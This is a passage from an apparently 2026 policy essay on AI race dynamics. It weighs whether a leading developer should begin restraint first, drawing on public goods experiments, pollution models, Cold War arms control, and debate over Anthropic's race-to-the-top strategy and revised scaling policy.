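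Every company can make the same excuse. The second-placed company can say that the third would catch up, and the leader can point to both. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes this pattern in a discussion of companies that might one day mistreat digital copies of human minds. If every company acts on its fear of competitors, together they create the competition each feared. If they all ignored that fear, much of the reason for it would disappear.

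This means the companies behind the leader help to set the pace. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country has no urgent need to race to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, if its rivals have no plans to build it quickly. A leading company with nobody close behind could similarly take its time. In Gan's calibration, two competing laboratories take about 28 months to get through the dangerous period, and adding a third cuts this to 18.

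Good intentions can add to the pressure to race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls one version "benevolent preemption". A developer believes that its rivals are less careful, concludes that the world is safer if it builds powerful AI first, and speeds up, which gives its rivals more reason to hurry too. The paper cites Amodei as an example. Amodei rejected that description of his strategy in November, writing that his company does not aim to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

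In the same essay, though, he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", even as it lets a company pull others towards better practices with more force. He adds that Anthropic has tried for six years to manage this tension and has made many mistakes. The admission carries some weight because it counts against the strategy he was defending. He doesn't say how large the effect is, or whether being close behind has a similar one.

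The leader and its rivals probably push each other to move faster. The leader shows its rivals what is possible and gives their investors a reason to fund it. A rival two months behind gives the leader a reason not to stop, while one ten months behind puts much less pressure on it. If the leader and its closest rival set the pace together, each has a reason to slow down because it helps set that pace, and the leader's reason is only somewhat stronger.

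## Whether rivals follow when the strongest party moves first

If the leader and its closest rival set the pace together, a halt by one does far more good when the other halts too, so a duty to start restraint matters more if rivals follow. Economists have often tested whether people cooperate after seeing someone else cooperate first, but rarely whether it matters that the first mover is the strongest. That part of the answer has to come from theory and the early history of nuclear weapons.

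### Experiments in which one player goes first

The usual experiment is the public goods game. Each member of a small group receives some tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot, which pays out equally to everybody. *Leading by example with and without exclusion power in voluntary contribution experiments* (Güth, Levati and colleagues, 2006) used groups of four. Each player received 25 tokens in each of 16 rounds, and every token in the pot paid each member 0.4. If all four gave everything, each finished the round with 40 tokens, against 25 if nobody gave. But a token in the pot returns only 0.4 to the person who gave it, so a selfish player keeps everything, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

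In some groups, one member contributed first while the others watched. People in these groups gave more than people in groups where everyone chose at once, especially when the first mover could exclude others from the group. Going first doesn't change the payoffs, so a selfish follower should still keep everything, and a selfish first mover who expects this should do the same.

In a meta-analysis of individual decisions from 14 experiments of this kind, Eisenkopf and Kölpin also found a gain. All the experiments picked the first mover at random. Players gave 37.9 per cent of their tokens on average in groups without a first mover and 50.7 per cent in groups with one. In the 11 experiments that ran both kinds of group, the difference was 11 to 13 percentage points. Contributions usually shrink as the rounds go on, and they shrank by about 1.2 points a round when everybody chose at once and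 about 0.7 when one player went first.

First movers gave 59.6 per cent of their tokens and followers only 47.8 per cent, so the followers earned more. A separate meta-analysis, *Leading-by-example in public goods experiments* (Eichenseer 2023), found that followers contribute about 79 per cent as much as the first mover, and that few people are willing to move first.

The first mover can still end up better off. Eisenkopf and Kölpin estimate that each follower gives roughly 0.7 tokens more for every extra token from the first mover. In the four-person game, three followers would then add 2.1 tokens to the first mover's one. Each player gets back 0.4 for each of those 3.1 tokens, or 1.24, which leaves the first mover 0.24 better off and each follower 0.54 better off. The estimate of 0.7 is probably too high, because first movers can see earlier rounds and may give more in groups that have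 already been generous. The first mover breaks even if each of the three followers adds half a token. A single follower would have to add one and a half. A developer whose halt might influence four rivals therefore has a better chance of gaining than a developer in a two-company race. But Eisenkopf and Kölpin also find that followers in larger groups match the first mover's giving less closely.

Experiments that imitate pollution have had mixed results. In *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment*, Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden had twelve groups of five people play ten rounds with a first mover and ten without. Players could invest in a "public bad", which earned the investor money but hurt everybody. Followers invested 15 per cent less in it on average when the first mover set a good example. In another experiment of this design, with nine groups, followers responded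 more strongly to a first mover who bore the same costs as they did than to one whose good example cost nothing.

Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, got a much worse result. They designed a game to test a model of pollution treaties. First movers initially chose abatement near the level that was best for the group, but few followers cooperated in return, and most exploited the first mover and anyone else who cooperated.

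The payoffs may explain the difference. In the standard public goods game, the selfish choice is to give nothing whatever others do, so a generous first mover doesn't make selfishness more attractive. In Sturm and Weimann's game, it is in each player's interest to cut some pollution, but to cut less when others cut more, so a leader's good example gives followers a selfish reason to do less.

Picking the first mover at random also hides a problem with volunteers, who may expect too much cooperation from others. *Who Makes a Good Leader?* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2012) found that groups did best when the first mover was cooperative by inclination. Those first movers also expected more cooperation from others, partly because people tend to assume that others resemble them. Similarly, a developer that volunteers to halt probably overrates its rivals' goodwill.

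In nearly all of these experiments, the first mover has as many tokens as everyone else and no power over the other players, so the results show the effect of going first but not of being ahead. The exceptions suggest that such power matters more than a good example. Gürerk and co-authors found that the ability to reward or punish individual members raised contributions more than a good example did, and that adding a good example to that ability did not raise them further. A leading AI company, unlike a government, has no lawful way to fine other developers.

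### Announced concessions

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States to wind down the arms race without waiting for a treaty. The United States would announce a series of small concessions, invite the Soviet Union to match them, and carry out each one on schedule, in a form the other side could check, even if the Soviet Union did not respond at first. Throughout, it would keep enough weapons to retaliate if the Soviet Union took advantage.

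Another psychologist, Svenn Lindskold, tested the idea over the following decades in laboratory prisoner's dilemma games against an opponent that the experimenter controlled. Announced concessions of Osgood's kind drew more cooperation than tit-for-tat, the rule of copying the other side's last move. Writers on negotiation have also cited Lindskold's work for the view that people are more likely to return a concession from a side at least as strong as they are. This is plausible, because a weak party's concession may look forced, while a strong party evidently had a choice. The evidence is thin, though, since students playing for small sums against a programmed opponent have little reason to fear it.

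Two episodes from the Cold War fit Osgood's proposal well. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states also refrained. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar steps eight days later. The United States was ahead in 1963, and in 1991 its rival was collapsing. But both sides had already wanted to take these steps for some time, and nobody keeps a full list of the concessions that went unanswered.

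The companies themselves have provided one small test of whether rivals follow. Anthropic did not stop when OpenAI halted in August 2026, and OpenAI's halt had ended before Anthropic announced its own delay in November. Rivals were quicker to copy the promise to give outside evaluators access, but that promise did not stop any training runs.

### When one side's cuts make the other cut less

Sturm and Weimann tested a model by the Norwegian economist Michael Hoel. In *Global environmental problems* (1991), Hoel asked what happens if one country cuts its pollution by more than its own interests require. Suppose two countries, A and B, share a pollutant. A total cut of *q* is worth 12*q* − *q*²/2 to each of them, and a cut of *x* costs the country making it *x*²/2. (These functions are an illustration, not Hoel's.) If A cuts *a*, B's best choice is to cut (12 − *a*)/2, and A's best choice depends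 on B's cut in the same way.

| | A's cut | B's cut | A's net gain | B's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own interest | 4 | 4 | 56 | 56 |
| A cuts more, B adjusts | 6 | 3 | 49.5 | 63 |
| They agree on the best equal cuts | 4.8 | 4.8 | 57.6 | 57.6 |

When A cuts two more units, total pollution falls by only one, because B responds by cutting one less. A ends up worse off and B better off. The effect on later talks may be worse. Before A's move, an equal agreement would have raised B's payoff from 56 to 57.6. If A will now cut six units with or without a treaty, B gets 63 by staying out and has no reason to sign unless A agrees to a larger cut than B does.

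Hoel found that a unilateral emissions cut would at best lower total emissions by less than the cut itself and could at worst raise them. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003) quotes Hoel's conclusion that it "might not be particularly sensible" for environmental groups to press their government to make such cuts.

B relaxes because each extra unit of pollution does more damage than the last, so once A has cut, an extra unit does less harm. Fudenberg and Koh's conjecture that a halt could embolden rivals follows the same logic. But a halt also reduces the follower's fear of being overtaken, which Hoel's model leaves out. Golombek and Hoel (2004) point out in *Unilateral Emission Reductions and Cross-Country Technology Spillovers* that standard models also treat each country's technology as fixed, although a country that cuts its emissions may develop cheaper ways of doing so, which can then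 spread. A developer that halts and publishes better methods for monitoring its models would likewise make restraint easier for its rivals.

Brandt objects that Hoel leaves out what a country's cut can reveal about costs. Suppose the costs of cutting pollution are similar everywhere and one country has found out they are low. It can't prove this by announcing it. But if it makes a large cut that it would not have made if costs were high, other countries can infer that cutting is cheap and will cut more themselves. In Brandt's model, such a cut leaves the country that makes it better off, provided costs are closely related across countries.

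The leading AI developer sees the newest models first. If it reports a serious danger, rivals may suspect a ploy to slow them down. The claim is easier to believe if the developer also stops an expensive training run, because a company that had found nothing would be unlikely to do that.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the leader sincerely wants mutual restraint. A sincere leader would publish an essay calling for restraint nine times in ten, and an insincere one six times in ten, because publishing one sacrifices little. After reading the essay, the rival should raise its estimate to 39 per cent. A sincere leader would halt a major run six times in ten, and an insincere one only once in ten, so a halt should raise the estimate from 30 to 72 per cent. In the assurance problem set out earlier, the rival follows only if the chance is above one half, so the halt would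 persuade the rival to follow and the essay would not. If outsiders suspect that the run had failed anyway, the halt is little better evidence of sincerity than the essay.

Brandt also warns, consistent with the experiments, that the country that moves first will probably be disappointed, because it is usually the one with the highest estimate of how much others will respond. He compares this to the winner's curse at an auction, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

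### One laboratory's restraint against a rule for all

Gan studies the same question numerically for AI. In the three-laboratory race described earlier, one laboratory commits to using less than the usual half of its computing power for research, and the other two choose their best response. Gan compares the outcome with the result of a rule holding all three to the lower share.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' share in response | Risk if it acts alone | Risk if the rule binds all three |
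|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

The 0.06 per cent in the top row is the share that would be best for the three laboratories jointly, and it amounts to a near-total stop. One laboratory acting alone achieves 27 to 30 per cent of the risk reduction that the rule would bring.

Even so, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 per cent would be an enormous achievement for one company. Most of the reduction comes from the restrained laboratory removing its own share of the danger, which would bring the risk down to about 61 per cent even if the rivals did not react. The rivals' slower pace accounts for only the last four points. The restrained laboratory's chance of the commercial prize falls from one in three to about one in a hundred. By Gan's measure of a laboratory's interests, which includes its own survival, the laboratory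 ends up about a fifth worse off than if it had kept racing.

Gan shows that when one of *N* equally advanced laboratories slows down slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each laboratory would have without it. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. With two laboratories the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows. With three it is 3, the value Gan assumes, so a small slowdown by one laboratory does not change the others' speed. With five it is 15. If the five large American developers were equally advanced and the prize were still worth only three times what each would have without it, a modest slowdown by one would make the other four speed up.

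This happens because a company's odds of winning affect how much it gains by hurrying. A company that is very likely to win has little more to gain, while an outsider whose chances have just improved has more reason to try. With Gan's prize, the incentive to hurry is strongest for a company with a one-in-three chance of winning.

A leader that holds back a little would therefore spur its rivals on, and only one that held back a great deal would reduce their incentive to hurry. If a laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals gives up six months of its lead, each rival's chance of the prize rises from 22 to 28 per cent, and by the formula in Gan's appendix the gain from hurrying grows by about 5 per cent. If the leader drops out altogether, each rival's chance rises to one half and the gain from hurrying falls slightly below its original level. This calculation applies the model beyond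 its assumption that laboratories start level. The racing experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han hints that followers instead become less reckless when the gap closes. Both effects look small compared with the difference between one company's restraint and a rule for everybody.

### The only nuclear power makes an offer

On September 11, 1945, when the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, Secretary of War Henry Stimson sent President Truman a memorandum on how to handle the new weapon. Stimson thought the Soviet Union would get the bomb eventually, and that American relations with the Soviets mattered more than whether this took four years or twenty.

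Stimson advised Truman to approach Moscow directly, after talking to the British. The United States might offer to stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same, and to lock away the bombs it already had. He wanted the offer to be "peculiarly the proposal of the United States", because he did not think the Soviets would take seriously a plan from a group that included many small countries. He also warned that negotiating while holding "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only deepen their distrust.

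Truman's cabinet discussed the advice on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, and was divided. The government chose to work through the new United Nations instead. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan there. An international authority would own or control the dangerous parts of the atomic industry everywhere, and would inspect the rest. Offenders would be sure to face punishment, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over what it knew.

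Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would first sign a convention against making or using atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. Controls would come afterwards, and the veto would stay. Each side wanted the other to bear the risk during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would open its territory to inspectors and give up its own project while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would give up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviets were building some.

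The United States kept making and testing atomic bombs during the talks, which did not help its proposal. On 1 July, about two weeks after Baruch's speech, it exploded one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in front of invited observers. At the end of December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

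Better terms might not have changed this. Stalin had set up a special committee to build a bomb in August 1945, before Stimson wrote, and he had little desire to let foreign inspectors travel freely in the Soviet Union. Stimson's advice was never tried, so we don't know whether it would have worked. The Baruch Plan does show that a leader's far-reaching offer can fail if its own sacrifice comes last. It is weaker evidence about American companies, because they share a government that could make both sides carry out their commitments in the agreed order.

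### The charge that a freeze locks in the lead

Baruch's plan would have had another weakness even if every country had complied. After the Americans destroyed their bombs, their scientists would still know how to make them, while the authority's rules would stop everyone else from learning. Trailing AI developers can object to a freeze for much the same reason. If every developer stops where it is, the leader keeps the best model, the customers who want it, and the ability to use it in its own research.

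Gan's contest formula gives a rough measure of this advantage. A one-year halt for everyone leaves the odds unchanged, so a leader 12 months ahead of two rivals keeps its 55 per cent chance of winning the prize, and each rival keeps its 22 per cent chance. Under a ceiling at the leader's present level, the rivals could catch up, and each of the three would have a one-in-three chance when the race resumed.

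The next table shows each company's prospects under the two arrangements, adjusted for the chance of catastrophe and expressed as a multiple of what it would have without the prize. It covers two views of the danger, both from Gan. A year's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent in the grave view, and from 25 to 10 per cent in the milder one. The figures leave out discounting, which would reduce them by about 3 per cent for a year's delay.

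| | No agreement | Freeze at present levels | Ceiling at the leader's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, grave danger | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.20 |
| Each follower, grave danger | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Leader, milder danger | 1.99 | 2.39 | 1.80 |
| Each follower, milder danger | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.80 |

In both cases, a freeze leaves the followers better off than no agreement, even though it preserves the leader's advantage. Objections to that advantage are therefore more about fairness and motive than about loss. A follower may still reject the offer if it thinks the danger is much smaller than the leader says, because it will then see only an attempt to keep it in second place.

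The ceiling removes that suspicion but puts the burden on the leader. A leader that believes in the grave danger should accept it, since 1.20 is nearly twice 0.66, while one that believes in the milder danger should refuse, because it does better with no agreement. With a lead of a year, the leader breaks even when the chance of catastrophe is between 35 and 40 per cent, but with a lead of four months it breaks even at only 15 to 20 per cent. So a leader's willingness to accept a ceiling is evidence of how dangerous it thinks the race is, at least if it weighs only its own interests.

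A proposal for restraint from a party that is behind raises the suspicion that the party wants time to catch up. In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a large series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing and called on the West to do the same. The United States was about to begin its own series and treated the announcement as propaganda. In March 2023 Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He had incorporated xAI earlier that month, and it did not yet have a model.

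Each proposal suited the side that made it, but that did not make either one wrong. All three nuclear powers stopped testing that autumn, and the halt lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union broke it. Almost any proposal will suit whoever makes it, so a rival has to look at the terms rather than dismiss it because the proposer stands to gain.

### An American pause as a signal to China

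The most ambitious proposal for moving first is Lifland's recommendation that the United States begin a pause before any agreement with China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland also reads Amodei as expecting a domestic slowdown to make the risk very small, whereas the AI Futures Project thinks reducing it that far would probably take international coordination.

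A pause by the strongest party would be a good signal of concern. It would be so expensive that a government would be unlikely to attempt it if it privately thought the danger was exaggerated. Current signals from the United States suggest a race instead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and notes that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence. It also argues that China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, and recommends that the United States adopt safety measures at home while seeking cooperation.

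If that reading of China is right, the two countries may be in something like an assurance problem, and an American pause could reassure Beijing. If it is wrong, a pause gives China time to catch up. Under Lifland's fallback, the United States would resume slowly if the talks failed and try to slow China down, which limits the damage.

The fallback also partly addresses Osgood's concern, because a pause backed by the ability to resume looks less like weakness. Yet it could weaken the signal of restraint. Chinese officials would know that measures to hold them back were ready in case they refused, and might see the whole plan as an attempt to contain them, much as Soviet officials saw Baruch's. American officials would also have to decide when the talks had failed, and opponents of the pause would press them to declare failure from the start. Lifland's condition that China must seem set on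 racing "come what may" is hard to meet, which protects the talks but gives China more time to gain ground.

A single company can't copy this plan. If it halted, it would lose its lead to American rivals long before Beijing had to respond, and China would have little reason to treat the company's halt as national policy. At most, the company could show Washington that a halt is possible.

### Terms that would make a leader's offer credible

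The American offer of 1946 left the leader's sacrifice until the end, so a credible offer should put some of it at the beginning. A leading developer could admit inspectors to its data centres a month before anyone else has to. Stimson's plan to impound American bombs would similarly have given Moscow something to look at early. Early inspection would expose some of the developer's secrets without slowing its research, and it would let rivals judge whether the inspections would catch cheating before they rely on them.

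The limit should be a ceiling at the leader's present level instead of a freeze. Followers could keep training until they reached it, while the leader would stop at once. The leader would then go first without having to stop on trust before an agreement existed, because its halt would be the agreement's first step. It would also have to refrain from secretly improving its next model while followers caught up. Inspectors would need to watch this most closely, which would be easier if the agreement covered computing power used for research as well as the release of finished models.

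Sharing discoveries would go further. Gan shows that if every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and self-interest would lead them to the pace that is best for them jointly. The result holds only if all of them take part. A leader that published alone would mostly speed up its followers, and its findings would also reach Chinese laboratories and less careful ones. Safety findings are better to share before an agreement, because they make it easier for others to halt and are useful even if the talks fail.

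The leader also has to specify what happens if a rival refuses its offer. Hoel's example shows the danger of promising to hold back whatever the others do, since a rival that already benefits from the leader's restraint gains less by signing. The leader should therefore make most of its restraint conditional on rivals joining, and say publicly when it will resume if none do. A short initial halt of perhaps a few weeks could still serve as a signal, as long as it interrupts work that the company plainly wanted to do. OpenAI's halt in August came soon after the Hugging Face attack, so rivals could see it as a repair rather than as restraint.

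Finally, the leader should avoid contradicting its offer during the talks, as the Americans did at Bikini. A company could do this by signing large new contracts for computing power that make sense only if the race continues, or by lobbying against the law that would enforce the agreement. Competition law makes Stimson's direct approach harder for companies, so private talks would probably need a government official in the room. The leader could approach its nearest rival first, since an agreement between the two would remove most of the pressure on each, and then offer the same terms to the rest.

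## The case for keeping the lead in order to shape norms

Each of these terms takes something from the leader, and some people who worry about AI think a careful leader should not give it up. They believe such a company already makes the industry safer by being in front, because rivals copy its habits and legislators listen to it. The argument has three premises:

1. The developer in front has more influence than any other on the industry's practices and on the laws that govern it.
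2. A careful leader uses this influence better than the developer that would replace it.
3. A leader that spends its lead forfeits the influence.

If all three claims are true, a careful leader should protect its lead and has no duty to propose restraint first. The argument from leverage also begins with the leader's influence, but its conclusion is that the leader should use that influence to organise restraint now.

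### The race to the top

Amodei, the best-known defender of this view, calls it the race to the top. In his November essay, he explains how he expected a careful company to improve the whole field. The company publishes safety techniques that others can adopt. Its responsible practices attract the best staff, so rivals have to match those practices. It also shares its analyses of risk, which helps the public supervise the industry. He thinks such a company can make the total risk from AI lower than it would be without the company.

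His main example is recruitment. Anthropic has hired many people who chose it because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. Whenever a candidate accepts, he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down that you chose Anthropic because of X". Once a few have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and the press.

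This probably works best for practices that burden a company less than losing a good researcher would. A rival that keeps losing candidates over a practice can weigh adopting it against losing more of them. Publishing a safety policy is easily worth a few hires, but stopping a training run for three months is not. Mowshowitz also points out that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic has a reason to cite such a practice, so rivals may overestimate how much it matters to applicants. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

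Amodei thinks a company can raise its rivals' standards more effectively from the front, where it "can pull others upward with more force". He put it more strongly in an October reply to the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, calling the forces behind the race to the top "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, 2026). But a company can be at the frontier without being first, and a footnote to the November essay concedes that a company further back can also raise its rivals' standards, though less powerfully.

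That footnote matters because the lead helps a company shape norms only to the extent that it gives the company more influence than it would have in second place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival adopts a given practice 50 per cent of the time when the leader starts it and 40 per cent of the time when the second-placed company does. Keeping the lead then raises the chance of adoption by ten percentage points. Amodei also accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, so the benefit of that increase has to outweigh the harm from the extra speed.

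Recruitment may even work less well for the leader in one respect. If a researcher turns down a company for a rival with better models, the company can't easily tell whether she chose the rival for X or for its models. If she chooses a rival with slightly weaker models, X is a much more convincing explanation.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 rests on the same reasoning. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, the company defined levels of dangerous capability, attached safeguards to each, and promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

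Anthropic's promise was never quite unconditional. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund trace an escape clause through versions of the policy. At first the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor close to causing a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, in which case Anthropic would also press the US government to act.

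Under the new version, Anthropic begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do the same or if it has a clear lead. Previously, it began with strong safeguards and could relax them if rivals did not match them. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some future ones, including protection against hostile states stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry.

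Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping would not help anyone, and that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

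In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three practical difficulties. Its models had begun to pass the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. American politics had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to put in place alone. A report by the RAND research institute described the highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

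A developer has good reasons not to make promises it can't keep. Williams and Freund thought that leaving the promise in place and then using the escape clause would have been worse, because Anthropic would have been tempted to argue that each model added little risk. They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer it to a commitment that the company would not follow.

The claim about the weakest protections is less convincing. If the leader pauses, the next most capable developer sets the pace, and that company may be nearly as careful as the leader. The least careful developer sets the pace only if it is next in line or if everyone ahead of it also stops. According to the policy, the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

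### The same argument for a country

Amodei's objection to letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first applies the norm-shaping argument to countries instead of companies. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Anthropic listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" among the subjects that deserved more attention.

The claim about replacement is more persuasive when the rival is Chinese. People who see little difference between Anthropic and Google may see a very large one between the American and Chinese governments. But the leader has less influence abroad. American companies compete for researchers much more with each other than with Chinese companies, and a California law does not bind a developer in Hangzhou. Published safety techniques do cross borders, as do agreements between governments, such as the AI incident hotline that the White House took steps to set up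 with China in September.

Chinese observers also have reason to doubt an American company's motives. In June, Anthropic called on the major labs to slow down or temporarily pause their frontier research. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing only days earlier, at a valuation close to a trillion dollars.

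Even at its strongest, the national argument gives little reason to protect one company's lead over its American rivals. Suppose the leading American company is nine months ahead of the best Chinese developer and another American company is seven months ahead. If the leader stopped until its American rival caught up, the country's lead would shrink by two months. Someone who cares only about the lead over China should therefore not mind much which American company is in front. They would object mainly to a joint halt by all the American companies that lasted longer than the national lead.

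### Which practices spread, and from whom

Several safety practices have appeared since 2023, and other companies copied some of them, which allows a rough check of the claim that the front-runner has the most influence. The table gives the position in the AI race of the company that started each practice, though some of these positions are debatable.

| Practice | Who started it | Position at the time | What others did |
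|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Anthropic, September 2023 | Behind OpenAI | 11 other companies followed by early 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind within the first few months |
| Promising to pause if safeguards are not ready | Anthropic, September 2023 | Behind OpenAI | Some adopted weaker forms, and Anthropic dropped its own in 2026 |
| Strong filters against bioweapons requests | Anthropic, May 2025 | At or near the front | Some companies added similar filters |
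| Halting training to improve safety | OpenAI, August 2026 | At or near the front | Anthropic did not halt |
| Giving evaluators access like an employee's | Anthropic, September 2026 | Probably behind OpenAI | OpenAI promised the same |

The framework that spread furthest came from Anthropic, which in September 2023 was a smaller challenger to OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was the strongest model. Anthropic's own review counts the framework as a success of the race to the top. This is good evidence for Amodei's footnote, but it does little to show that a company has to lead in order to shape norms.

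Governments also deserve some of the credit. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and California, New York and the European Union later made them compulsory for large developers. Basu writes that President Trump extracted the White House Accord from the companies, and Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president's leadership. Amodei describes the accord as an industry-wide step similar to Anthropic's own promise on evaluators. Both accounts could be partly right, because a government can more easily ask every company for something that one already does.

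Five cases are too few to separate the effect of a company's rank from everything else that differed between them. They do suggest that how much a practice slows research matters at least as much as rank in whether other companies copy it. Companies copied the practices that left their research running at full speed, but none copied the August halt, although it came from a company at or near the front.

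Influence can also lower standards. Williams and Freund worry that companies which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken their own promises to pause, without adding the new risk reports that Anthropic introduced to compensate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (April 2026), Mowshowitz similarly thought that endorsing "the impossibility of cooperation" would make others less willing to bear losses for safety. He also considered Anthropic's models clearly at the frontier by then. If companies at the front have the most influence, the change did more harm than it would have when Anthropic was a smaller challenger.

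### Careful compared with whom

The second premise compares the leader with its likely replacement, so a leader with serious faults could still satisfy it. This limits what the best-known attack on Anthropic, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, can establish. The Center for AI Safety published it on 18 November, the day before the company's shares began trading. The statement says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company", that the company races to build self-improving AI while warning of the danger, and that it uses its reputation for safety to win investors, employees and the public. It also accuses the company of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

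More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*). The signatories include people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, campaigners for a pause, and moral philosophers such as Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. They can agree that Anthropic falls short of its own claims without agreeing on whether OpenAI or Google would be a better leader, and the statement does not compare the companies as leaders.

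Anthropic changed its safety commitments more quietly in 2025 than in February, when it published its reasons at length. The company had promised that before releasing a model that needed one level of safeguards, it would define the next level. It dropped that promise in a policy update in March. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May the company released Claude 4 Opus, its first model to need the stricter safeguards, without having defined the level above them. That month, Anthropic also stopped requiring its security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders.

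Amodei had answered most of the statement's charges a month before it appeared, in his reply to Calvin. He listed things Anthropic had done for safety in the previous year at considerable commercial expense. It had supported California's SB 53, which requires safety frameworks, and argued for a stronger version. It had also delayed its Mythos model, installed very strict filters on biology, clashed with the Pentagon and refused to sell to Chinese companies. He defended the February policy as necessary flexibility and admitted that Anthropic could have handled some other matters better. Mowshowitz accepts that the losses were real but thinks that in several cases other considerations had forced the company's decision.

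Lobbying is the most direct test of whether a careful leader shapes law well. In October, someone leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. Calvin objected that it would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz thought it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, explained that the draft translated the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would ultimately like to see in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

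By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The leak and the criticism may have changed the company's position, or it may have held that view all along. Either way, outsiders could object only because the draft became public, which is a reason not to rely on a careful company's private influence. PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reported that analysts and former government evaluators similarly suspected both companies of wanting to set the terms of their own safety rules.

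Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, raised a different objection, warning of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good" (quoted in Constantin 2026, *'Not a safe AI company'*). Benevolent preemption relies on this reasoning, and any developer can use it, although at most one can be the most careful. A company is also a poor judge of its own case, especially after raising more than $81 billion from investors, as Anthropic did that week. The second premise therefore needs support from someone other than the leader, such as evaluators who have seen inside several companies.

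#### When the "top" is too low

Mowshowitz grants that rivals imitate Anthropic but thinks this does too little good. He reads Amodei as admitting that Anthropic races to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, which encourages rivals to do both. That might be a fair exchange if the best safety practices were good enough to prevent a catastrophe, but Mowshowitz calls them "woefully inadequate".

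Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Amodei believes that careful training, good safeguards and a willingness to hold models back can make the risks very small. On that view, spreading good practice removes most of the danger. Mowshowitz thinks today's methods will fail on much more capable systems, however diligently companies apply them. If he is right, a leader that teaches its rivals those methods mostly gives them false confidence.

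A careful developer's presence is a net benefit only if it reduces the danger from its rivals by more than the danger it adds. Suppose it adds half as much danger as each rival, and the dangers add up. With two rivals, it must cut the danger from each by more than a quarter, and with four, by more than an eighth. The required cut grows if its presence also makes the others hurry. Nobody has measured the actual effect, but a careful company is clearly more useful in a crowded industry than in a race between two.

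### Whether a shorter lead means less influence

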